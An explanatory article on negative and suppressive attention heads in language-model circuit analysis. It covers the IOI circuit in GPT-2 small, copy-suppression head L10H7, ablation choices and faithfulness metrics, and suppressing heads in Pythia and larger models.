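# Negative and suppressive components in circuit explanations of language models

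## What are circuits, and what makes a component negative?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain those scores in terms of the network's internal parts, often by proposing circuits. A circuit is a set of parts, and the connections between them, that researchers claim is responsible for the model's behaviour on one task.

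Most components of a circuit push the model towards the answer it gives, but some push against that answer, strongly enough that deleting them improves the model's measured performance on the task. A circuit that leaves out these negative components can therefore score higher than the model it is meant to explain, and it isn't obvious how to interpret such a score. It also isn't obvious which components count as negative, because that depends on several choices the experimenter makes before measuring anything.

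### How a transformer adds up its answer

The best-studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer from OpenAI, released in 2019. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 10.7, also written L10H7, is head 7 of layer 10.

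The components communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel that does no processing of its own. Each component computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. After the last layer, the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and every component's output. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts that sum into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

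Because the unembedding is linear, we can split any logit into contributions from each component. A layer normalisation rescales the vector just before the unembedding, so the split is exact only if we hold the scaling factor fixed. We say that a head lowers the logit of "Mary" when its output has a negative projection onto the unembedding direction for "Mary".

An attention head's QK matrix determines where the head attends by comparing the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier ones. A separate OV matrix determines what the head adds to the residual stream once it attends there. In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads had OV matrices that appeared to copy, meaning that attending to a token tends to raise that token's own logit. The architecture doesn't require this sign. If the sign of the OV matrix were reversed and the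 QK matrix left unchanged, a copying head would attend to the same tokens but lower their logits.

### The IOI task and the logit difference

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit behind a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name occurs twice, is the subject. One can solve every such prompt by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. The researchers generated the prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

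Their main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Here is an invented example, with the two logits split into contributions.

| Component | Adds to "Mary" | Adds to "John" | Adds to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head P | +4.0 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Head N | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Head D | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Everything else | +12.0 | +12.5 | −0.5 |
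| Whole model | 14.5 | 11.5 | 3.0 |

A lead of 3.0 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John", since $e^3 \approx 20$. Removing head N's contribution raises the lead to 4.5, and removing head D's lowers it to 1.5. All N does is lower the right name's logit by 1.5, and all D does is lower the wrong name's by the same amount. In the real GPT-2 small, the lead averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name was more probable than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

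Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue for measuring effects in logits rather than probabilities, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, whereas its effect on a probability depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Adding 2 to a logit might move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. However, the logit difference misses anything that changes both names' logits equally, and it can rise merely because the wrong answer's logit fell. Damaging the model indiscriminately can cause such a rise if the model initially favoured the wrong answer.

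### Ablation, direct effects and indirect effects

Real components don't come with a table of contributions to everything downstream, so researchers ablate them. They overwrite a component's output during a run and see what happens to the metric. There are several things one can overwrite it with:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, however, and later components may rely on the usual average output as a kind of constant offset.
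- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some reference set of prompts.
- Counterfactual ablation, also known as resample ablation, puts in the output that the component produced on one other prompt, usually a variant of the original with some key fact altered.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over prompts from the same template with three unrelated names instead of the usual two. This removes information that depends on which name occurs twice, while keeping whatever is the same across those prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next.

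The choice of ablation method can change which components belong in a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One connection in it carries only information about position, which is identical for every input. Zero ablation removes that information and breaks the model, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Under resample ablation it doesn't, because resampling replaces the information with an identical copy. Three automated search methods had failed to recover the full "true" circuit when it was defined using zero ablation but the methods used resample ablation. All three recovered it perfectly once the ablation methods matched. Miller and colleagues conclude that one can't separate the task from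 the ablation method, which seems right to me as a matter of logic, not just in this example.

Ablating a head can affect the answer by two routes. The direct effect runs from the head's output to the logits without passing through any later attention head, while the indirect effect runs through later heads that use that output. To isolate the direct effect, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. They run the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual one, then rerun the original with the chosen head's output taken from the counterfactual run and every other head frozen at its original value. MLPs and layer normalisation recompute as usual, so any change in the logit difference cannot have passed through the other heads. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues named Negative Name Mover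 Heads, increased it.

### Three criteria for a circuit

More formally, one can treat the model $M$ as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them, and a circuit $C$ as a subgraph. To run the circuit on its own, one ablates everything outside it and reads the logits. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes and covers 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position.

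Write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when only $C$ is running, and $F(M)$ for that of the whole model. Wang and colleagues ask three things of a circuit. The first is **faithfulness**, meaning that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

should be small. For the IOI circuit it was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score.

Faithfulness is easy to satisfy with half an explanation. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. **Completeness** addresses this by asking that, for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

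$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that one has also knocked out the components in $K$. Let $K$ be the whole of the one mechanism that the circuit includes. The circuit is now empty and fails, while the model carries on with the other mechanism, and the gap exposes the omission. Checking every subset is hopeless (26 heads already make about 67 million), so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search for the worst case. The greedy search found subsets with large gaps.

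**Minimality** guards against padding. For every component $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other circuit components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the model with two mechanisms, removing a part of one does nothing while the other still works, but it matters a great deal once $K$ has disabled the other. The bars denote absolute values, so a component that lowers the score can pass this test just as well as one that raises it.

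The invented table shows that these criteria can miss omitted components. A circuit that contains head P and "everything else" but neither N nor D has a logit difference of 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0, exactly the model's, because the two omissions cancel. Completeness doesn't reveal them, because the contributions in the table add up, so the omissions still cancel whichever subset one knocks out. The criterion can expose such a pair only if the components affect one another's contributions.

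Many later papers express faithfulness as a ratio. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the metric and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means that it matches the model. Unlike the absolute difference, the ratio shows the direction of a miss. If the empty circuit in the invented example scores 0, then leaving out only D gives $f = 0.5$ and leaving out only N gives $f = 1.5$, though both are 1.5 logits away from the model.

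Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the components that help performance, and the other is to find every component with a measurable effect, including harmful ones. A faithfulness score of 1.5 is better than 1 for the first goal but counts as an error for the second.

The other metric names also vary in meaning between papers, so readers have to check the formulas before comparing scores. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), completeness means that ablating the circuit should bring the metric down to the level of the empty model, so a perfect score is 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another) and minimality by the fraction of edges in the circuit.

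### Negative relative to what?

A component is negative if its presence lowers the chosen task metric, so that ablating it raises the metric. The definition does not specify the metric, the prompts, or the baseline for comparison.

Whether a component is negative depends on the metric. A head that lowers the logits of both "Mary" and "John" by 1 has no effect on their logit difference. But it lowers the probability of "Mary", because other tokens gain on both names, so it is negative if the metric is probability. If the metric is KL divergence from the full model, components can't be classed as positive or negative, because the full model scores 0 by definition and every ablation that changes the output increases the divergence.

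Whether a head appears negative can depend on the choice of prompts. L10H7 is one of the two heads that lower the logit of the correct name on IOI prompts. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. There it reduces the model's loss, the penalty for giving low probability to the token that comes next, mostly through its direct effect on the logits. The head lowers the logits of tokens that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared in the text. This often corrects a mistake in ordinary text, but on IOI prompts the suppressed token is the correct answer. So "negative head" describes what L10H7 does on a narrow task, but would be a poor description of its overall effect on the model.

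Whether a component looks negative also depends on the value that replaces its output. Suppose a neuron takes 1.5 off the right answer's score on a given prompt, but takes 2.0 off the same token's score on average over the reference prompts. Under zero ablation, the right answer gains 1.5, so the neuron looks negative. Under mean ablation, the right answer loses 0.5, so the neuron looks helpful. The replacement value also affects the scores of whole circuits. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 heads running alone scored +1.26 on one kind of label when resampled values replaced the other outputs, and +1.62 when averages did. The intact model scored +1.14.

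A component's sign also depends on the state of the rest of the model. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three main heads that copy the right name to the output, the direct effect of head 10.7 on the logit difference changed from negative to slightly positive, even though the head's weights and the prompts were unchanged. A sign measured in the intact model therefore may not hold inside a circuit where most other components are ablated.

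### Suppressive components that help

A suppressive component lowers the logits of particular tokens, or the model's confidence in general. Whether it is also negative depends on which tokens it lowers. Heads D and N in the invented table are both suppressive, but only N is negative, since D helps. The literature often doesn't clearly separate the two terms. For instance, McDougall and colleagues define "Negative Heads" as heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular completions, which describes suppression but not its effect on the score for any task.

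The IOI circuit itself depends on suppression. At the end of the prompt, its S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S is for "subject") attend mostly to the second "John". Their output enters the queries of later name-copying heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John" and so more to "Mary". The suppression acts on attention, so it lowers the logit of "John" relative to "Mary" only indirectly.

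Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. They found that the heads carry two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact, −0.99 with the position signal inverted, and −3.16 with both inverted. In the last case, the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". These heads inhibit something, as their name suggests, but the task would fail without their signal.

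Other models have heads that work more like head D and directly lower the wrong name's logit. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes heads that attend to the repeated name and reduce its logit. It labels them "S-Inhibitor" heads, which is confusingly close to the name of a different mechanism. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports similar heads in models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, the experimenters replaced one head's output at a time with its average and picked the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name. All three heads they picked attend to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lower its logit. In the smallest model, the head puts 93% of its attention there.

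## Where have negative components been found?

The best-documented negative components are heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of the correct name on IOI prompts. Researchers have since found heads in several other models that suppress tokens in much the same way. However, some of these heads lower the logits of wrong answers and so help with the task, even where researchers call them "negative".

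### Two heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across heads 10.7 and 11.10 while searching for the heads that write the answer. They path patched each head's output at the last token of the prompt, and most heads had little effect on the logit difference. Patching a few heads in the last layers lowered it sharply, as expected for heads that help, but patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

A head could cause such a rise by attending to the wrong name and copying it, or by attending to the right name and suppressing it. To find out what the heads write, Wang and colleagues calculated a copy score for each one:

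1. Take the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, which gives what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding to get logits.
4. Check whether the name is among the five highest logits.

The copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples in which the name ranks among the top five tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so this is very unlikely to happen by chance. The three main name-copying heads scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

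Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of the OV matrix for heads 10.7 and 11.10 and recalculated the copy score. If a head pushes a name to the bottom of the ranking, flipping the sign moves the name to the top. The two heads had a negative copy score of 98%, against 12% for the average head. They otherwise behave like the name-copying heads, including in where they attend, so they attend to the right name and then lower its logit. The copy score doesn't use the heads' attention patterns, so it supports this reading independently of the path patching.

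With both heads (10.7 and 11.10) knocked out, the IOI circuit had a logit difference of 4.07, compared with about 3.10 when intact. Putting back only 10.7 reduced it to 3.13, and putting back only 11.10 reduced it to 3.27. Either head alone therefore causes most of the pair's reduction, so anyone who knocked out just one might conclude that it hardly mattered.

Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads might limit the loss on prompts where the model's answer is wrong, because they make the model less confident.

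### The same behaviour on random tokens

IOI prompts are very uniform, so a head might look negative because of a quirk in the templates. As a check on the circuit, Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. In the second half, a model can predict the next token by finding where the current token occurred earlier and copying the token that followed it. Researchers call heads that do this induction heads. Most of the name-copying heads raised the logit of the correct next token on these sequences, but 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it.

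In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described heads that reverse the induction pattern, which they called "anti-copying prefix search" heads. Such a head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and suppresses the token that followed it. McDougall and colleagues, who call these anti-induction heads, tested whether they were the same heads that suppress the correct answer in IOI. They scored heads in several model families on how much they suppressed tokens in repeated random sequences and in IOI prompts. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. Head 10.7 scored highest on both.

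Random tokens have no names or grammar, so head 10.7 can't be following a rule specific to indirect objects. The correlation is less informative about heads in general. It excludes any head that suppresses tokens in one setting and promotes them in the other, so we can't use it to estimate how often heads do this.

McDougall and colleagues also looked for copy suppression in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They used the model's weights to measure how reliably each head would attend to the token the model was about to predict, which is how head 10.7 picks its targets. The two heads that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on IOI.

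Researchers have found weaker instances of copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. EleutherAI trained Pythia without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and gave it separate embedding and unembedding matrices, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. So copy suppression doesn't require dropout or a shared matrix, though either might make it stronger.

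### A "negative" head that lowers the wrong answer

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium and found one active "negative mover head", 19.1. It lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, as 10.7 does in GPT-2 small. But 19.1 attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name, so it lowers the wrong answer's logit, which makes it suppressive but not negative on this task. In their path patching, it was the most important head for the logit difference.

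Heads 10.7 and 19.1 differ in where they attend. Merullo and colleagues traced the inputs to 19.1's queries to a mostly different set of earlier heads than the ones that steer the ordinary name-copying heads. They suggest that the larger model may have enough capacity to control 19.1 and the name-copying heads separately. GPT-2 medium seems to contain both helpful and harmful suppressors, since the three heads that McDougall and colleagues found most negative presumably don't include one that raises the logit difference.

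Helpful and harmful suppressors are easy to confuse even within GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues list head 9.7 among the backup heads, which take over when the main name-copying heads are ablated. Unlike most of that group, it attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit, as head 19.1 does. Head 8.10 is an S-Inhibition Head in the IOI circuit, where it helps the model choose the right name. McDougall and colleagues nevertheless count it among the negative heads because it makes the model's predictions less concentrated.

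### The Colored Objects task

Merullo and colleagues then examined a second task, Colored Objects, in the same model, GPT-2 medium. After one solved example, a typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. The model always answered with one of the three colours in the question but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three.

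Of the 32 heads that Merullo and colleagues counted, the IOI and Colored Objects circuits share 25 (78%). The main heads missing from the Colored Objects circuit are head 19.1 and three inhibition heads, which in IOI steer attention away from the repeated name.

On Colored Objects, head 19.1 contributed only about 1% of the logit difference. It put most of its attention on the first token, which researchers often take as a sign that a head is inactive, and typically less than 5% on the colour words. The inhibition heads were more active, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the correct one. Patching these heads, which IOI depends on, improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%, so they were slightly negative on this task.

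Merullo and colleagues next forced these heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 78.1% when they changed head 19.1 alone, to 81.5% when they changed only the three inhibition heads, and to 93.7% when they changed all four. The full intervention introduced no new mistakes.

The gain shows that head 19.1 can suppress colour words as well as names, and that its contribution can go from almost nothing to very large when only its attention changes. But the experimenters had to know the right answer to pick the two wrong colours, so the gain doesn't show that the model could have solved the task this way by itself.

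Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model fails to direct these heads properly on its own because information about which object the question concerns isn't ready when the inhibition heads run, in layers 12 and 13. That may be right for the inhibition heads, but it is less convincing for head 19.1, which runs several layers later.

### Copying comes before suppression in training

The Pythia models also have heads that lower the repeated name's score on IOI prompts. *Copying Before Suppression* traces these heads back through training, using the intermediate checkpoints EleutherAI released for each model. It measures accuracy as the share of prompts on which the correct name scores higher than the repeated one, so chance is 50%.

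Accuracy began near chance, fell well below it, and later rose to nearly 100%. It was lowest at step 1,000 or 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. Nine more runs of the 160-million-parameter model, with different random seeds, data orders or initial weights, all fell below chance too, to 27.7% on average.

The model's loss on a fixed sample of text kept falling throughout the dip, so the model wasn't getting worse in general. It also wasn't confidently giving the wrong name. At the lowest point of the dip in the 160-million-parameter model, the repeated name had a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts the most probable token was neither of them.

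To find the cause, the experimenters looked for heads whose output weakened the preference for the correct name, then tested them on separate prompts by replacing their outputs with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated. This improved the logit difference by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. When the experimenters changed only the name that the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, the heads' contribution shifted towards the substitute, so the heads were copying whichever name they read.

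The suppressing heads were nearly inactive at this stage. In the smallest of the three models, the head that later suppresses the repeated name put less than 1% of its attention on that name's second mention, compared with 85% a thousand steps later.

At the low point, then, the known negative components are heads that copy, whereas in the finished GPT-2 small they are heads that suppress.

The experimenters also transplanted the suppressing head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged.

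| Pythia model | Accuracy at the low point | Accuracy after transplant | Logit difference at the low point | Logit difference after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 31.7% | 68.7% | −0.75 | +0.85 |
| 410 million | 29.3% | 89.3% | −0.70 | +1.88 |
| 1 billion | 36.3% | 81.0% | −0.54 | +0.98 |

One head's weights closed between 35% and 68% of the gap in logit difference between the early and finished models. In the finished models, replacing that head's output with its average lowered the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59, in order of size. Accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99%, so other components must also favour the correct name.

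These suppressing heads all help with the task, and we can't tell from their history when or how heads like 10.7 form. It is also unclear why copying develops first. *Copying Before Suppression* suggests that suppression may become useful only once something makes the repeated name a strong candidate, or that the order may come from the training data.

The same order appeared in two GPT-2 models that researchers at Stanford trained independently. At step 1,500, replacing the head that would later become suppressing had almost no effect in either model. By the end of training, replacing the suppressing heads lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other. Different heads took on this role in the two models, so a suppressing head's position in one model doesn't reliably indicate where to find one in another.

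### How far does the evidence reach beyond small models?

The training experiments also covered larger Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters, but with a less targeted method. In the two largest, the experimenters replaced the whole residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name, across a band of layers. This helped early in training and hurt at the end, as it had in the smaller models. However, replacing the whole residual stream can't show that a particular head suppresses anything.

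The evidence from the largest models comes from their weights. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) describes MAPS, a method that classifies heads without running the model. MAPS combines a head's OV matrix with the embedding and unembedding matrices to give a table $M$. Each row shows how attending to one source token $s$ would change the logit of every output token.

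To test for suppression, one takes a list $D$ of token pairs $(s,t)$ and calculates the share for which $t$ is among the $k$ tokens that the head would lower most:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D}\mathbb{1}\left[t \in \text{top-}k(-m_s)\right].$$

Here $m_s$ is the row for $s$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The name suppression test pairs each name with itself, so it is much like the negative copy score. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if the share exceeds 15%. They applied the method to 20 relations, such as a country and its capital, as well as simple copying. Their counts for copying and suppressing the source token itself were as follows.

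| Model | Heads that copy names | Heads that suppress names | Heads that copy common words | Heads that suppress common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71 | 23 | 35 | 8 |
| Phi-2 | 25 | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Pythia 12B | 23 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

Across all the relations, between 20% and 36% of the heads that MAPS could classify implemented at least one form of suppression. Chance similarities between token embeddings are unlikely to explain this. When Elhelo and Geva applied the same test to random matrices, in five of the six models it classified none of them as implementing a relation. In the sixth, GPT-2 XL, it classified 5, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

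The counts for Llama shouldn't be compared directly with the others, because Elhelo and Geva used a larger $k$ to allow for Llama's larger vocabulary. They also ran ablations to check that the classifications matter in practice. For example, when they removed the heads in Pythia 12B that MAPS identified as name copiers, accuracy on a name-copying task fell from 100% to 24%. This supports the method, but those heads promote names, so the result doesn't show how much the suppressing heads affect the output.

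A more basic limitation is that MAPS leaves out the QK matrix, which determines where a head attends. It therefore may not distinguish heads that lower the right name from heads that lower the wrong one. The 8 name-suppressing heads in Llama-3.1 70B might be negative, helpful, or inactive on IOI.

The strongest evidence for heads that lower the right answer's score comes from GPT-2 small, with further support from GPT-2 medium. Ablations have also found individual heads that help by lowering a wrong answer's score, in models as large as a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. Larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, contain heads capable of suppression, but experiments haven't shown what those heads do on a given task. None of these experiments used a model released in 2025 or 2026, so they don't show whether current frontier models have negative heads like 10.7.

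## How does a copy suppression head work?

L10H7 is the better understood of the two negative heads in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues concluded that its main role on ordinary web text is copy suppression, which means lowering the logit of a token that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the context. The evidence for what the head writes is strong, but the evidence for how it attends to the right token is weaker.

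### One prompt, step by step

Take the prompt "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. **Copying.** Components in earlier layers add a vector to the residual stream at "and" that points along the unembedding direction for "love". If the model stopped there, "love" would have a high logit.
2. **Attention.** L10H7 computes its query from the residual stream at "and". That query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends to "love".
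3. **Suppression.** The head's OV matrix converts what it reads there into a vector that points away from the unembedding direction for "love". Adding this vector lowers the logit of "love".

In a blog post about the work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that ablating L10H7 makes the model continue with "love and love". The head needs no information about the proverb, and it doesn't supply "war". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "love" has a logit of 12 and "war" a logit of 11, so "love" is about 2.7 times as probable. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, "war" becomes about 2.7 times as probable as "love", though the logit of "war" hasn't changed.

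On IOI prompts, the prediction that L10H7 suppresses comes from the name-copying heads. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the input L10H7 receives from those heads with the heads' outputs on prompts containing three unrelated names. L10H7 then attended almost equally to the two names in the IOI prompt, with a gap of 0.08.

To see how common this is in web text, McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of completions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of the head's total reduction in loss. They sampled from these and counted a completion as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

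- Just before L10H7, a token from the context was among the model's ten most confident predictions.
- That token was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

In the sample, 80% of examples met all three criteria. In one example, the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" continues with "passwords". Earlier layers predict a second "Adobe", and head L10H7 suppresses that prediction.

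### What the head writes

Examples cover only the tokens that occur in them. To check the whole vocabulary, one can use the head's weights to calculate what the head would do if it put all its attention on a single token.

This requires a vector to represent each token. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found that later components often identify a token by the output of the first MLP more than by its raw embedding. McDougall and colleagues therefore pass each embedding through the first MLP and call the result the effective embedding. To check this choice, they deleted the raw embeddings from the residual stream just after the first MLP. The model's loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

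They then calculated the matrix

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The product follows much the same steps as the copy score, but for the whole vocabulary and not just names. Each column gives the effect of attending to one token, and the diagonal entry is the effect on that token's own logit.

For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. For 98.86% of tokens, it is in the bottom 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of", "the" and "to".

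The calculation assumes that the position contains information about only one token, which isn't true in real text. McDougall and colleagues therefore also looked at web text, taking every case where L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on a token. In 78.24% of these cases, that token was among the ten that the head's direct effect suppressed most. So the weights describe what the head writes in practice fairly well.

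### Semantic copy suppression

L10H7 often suppresses a different form of the attended word more than the attended token itself. In 42% of the cases from web text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was what McDougall and colleagues call semantically related to the attended one. They mean that the two differ in capitalisation, a leading space, singular or plural, or verb form, or that the tokeniser split the same word differently.

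| Token L10H7 attends to | Token it suppresses | How they are related | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| " prisons" | " prison" | Plural and singular | "-" |
| "VR" | " VR" | Leading space | " reality" |
| "keley" | " Berkeley" | Tokenisation | " California" |
| " Wrap" | " wrapping" | Verb form and capitalisation | " sealing" |

Related tokens tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so a head that suppresses one will partly suppress the other. McDougall and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the suppression of related tokens, because the average cosine similarity between the attended and most suppressed tokens was only 0.520, where 1 would mean identical directions. They suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may be a better name for the algorithm. But the name could mislead, because their definition of related tokens covers forms of the same word, such as "prison"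 and "prisons", and not words with similar meanings, such as "prison" and "jail".

### Where the head attends

To study the head's attention, McDougall and colleagues calculated a second matrix,

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

Each row of the matrix corresponds to one token. Its entries are the attention scores L10H7 would give to every possible earlier token if the residual stream at the current position were just the row token's unembedding vector, which represents a confident prediction of that token. If L10H7 attends most to the token the model is about to predict, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal. This is true for 95.72% of tokens.

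GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a vector that represents a prediction of "love" resembles one for the word "love" itself. A simpler explanation to rule out is therefore that L10H7 just attends to earlier copies of the current token. In the proverb, its query would then match an earlier "and" rather than "love".

McDougall and colleagues tested this by using the effective embedding for both the query and the key, so that the query represents the current token rather than a prediction. They ranked each diagonal entry within its row and took the median, including the small bias terms that the main calculation leaves out. They did the same for head 3.0, which is known to attend to earlier copies of the current token.

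| Head | Median rank when the query is a prediction | Median rank when the query is the current token |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | 1 | 78–79 |
| Head 3.0 | 1,910–1,937 | 2 |

The two heads show opposite patterns, so L10H7 isn't a plain token matcher. A rank of 78 out of 50,000 is still far better than chance, which suggests that L10H7 also tends weakly to match tokens. The heads that copy names in IOI had median ranks no better than 561 for any choice of vectors.

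These inputs are artificial, since a real residual stream contains much more than one prediction. On the completions where L10H7 helped most, McDougall and colleagues replaced the keys of its two most attended tokens with only their components along the effective embedding. Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21 before the change, and the median change was −0.09. The loss shrank to 0.06 when they instead used a representation of the token that drew on all the earlier layers, with attention to the rest of the text switched off. The matrix therefore identifies the right kind of token but doesn't accurately predict how strongly the head will attend to it.

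### Deleting everything except copy suppression

If copy suppression is the head's main role, deleting everything else the head does should not change the model's predictions much. McDougall and colleagues call this test copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA).

An attention head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token, weighted by the attention that token receives. CSPA applies two filters to these vectors:

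- The QK filter keeps the vectors from only 5% of the earlier tokens, namely those that the model predicts most strongly just before L10H7 runs. It replaces the rest with their averages.
- The OV filter reduces each vector to its component along the unembedding direction of the token it came from, and keeps that component only if it is negative.

In the proverb, CSPA removes almost all of the head's output except the part that comes from "love" and lowers the logit of "love".

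To score the result, McDougall and colleagues measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the predictions under CSPA, averaged over web text. They compare this with the divergence when one mean ablates the head's whole direct effect:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{CSPA}}}{D_{\text{mean ablation}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that CSPA leaves the predictions unchanged, while 0 means that it changes them as much as removing the head's direct effect does.

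CSPA explained 76.9% of the effect, the OV filter alone 81.1%, and the QK filter alone 95.2%, so most of the shortfall comes from the OV filter. That filter keeps only the direction of the exact token the head attends to, so some of what it removes may still be semantic copy suppression. In the 1% of completions where mean ablation changed the predictions most, CSPA explained 88.1%.

The QK filter is quite permissive. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the vectors from 50, and the model may consider some of those tokens unlikely. It also leaves the head's attention weights unchanged. So the 95.2% figure is good evidence that L10H7 mostly attends to tokens the model favours, but it doesn't show how the head finds them.

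### How much does 76.9% tell us?

The score depends on the metric. McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation using the change in loss instead of KL divergence and got 82% for the net change but only 45% for the absolute change.

Increases and decreases in loss can cancel in the net change. Suppose that mean ablation raises the loss by 0.30 on one completion and lowers it by 0.10 on another, while CSPA raises it by 0.10 on the first and lowers it by 0.08 on the second. The average net change is 0.10 under mean ablation and 0.01 under CSPA, so CSPA appears to explain 90% of the effect. The average absolute changes are 0.20 and 0.09, so by that measure CSPA explains only 55%.

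This matters a lot for L10H7 because the head raises the loss on a completion almost as often as it lowers it. The net score is reasonable for measuring how the head helps the model on average, but the absolute score is more relevant for predicting what the head does to a particular completion, and 45% is not very high. Copy suppression does better where the head matters most, with CSPA explaining 73.3% of the absolute change in the 1% of completions with the most extreme changes in loss.

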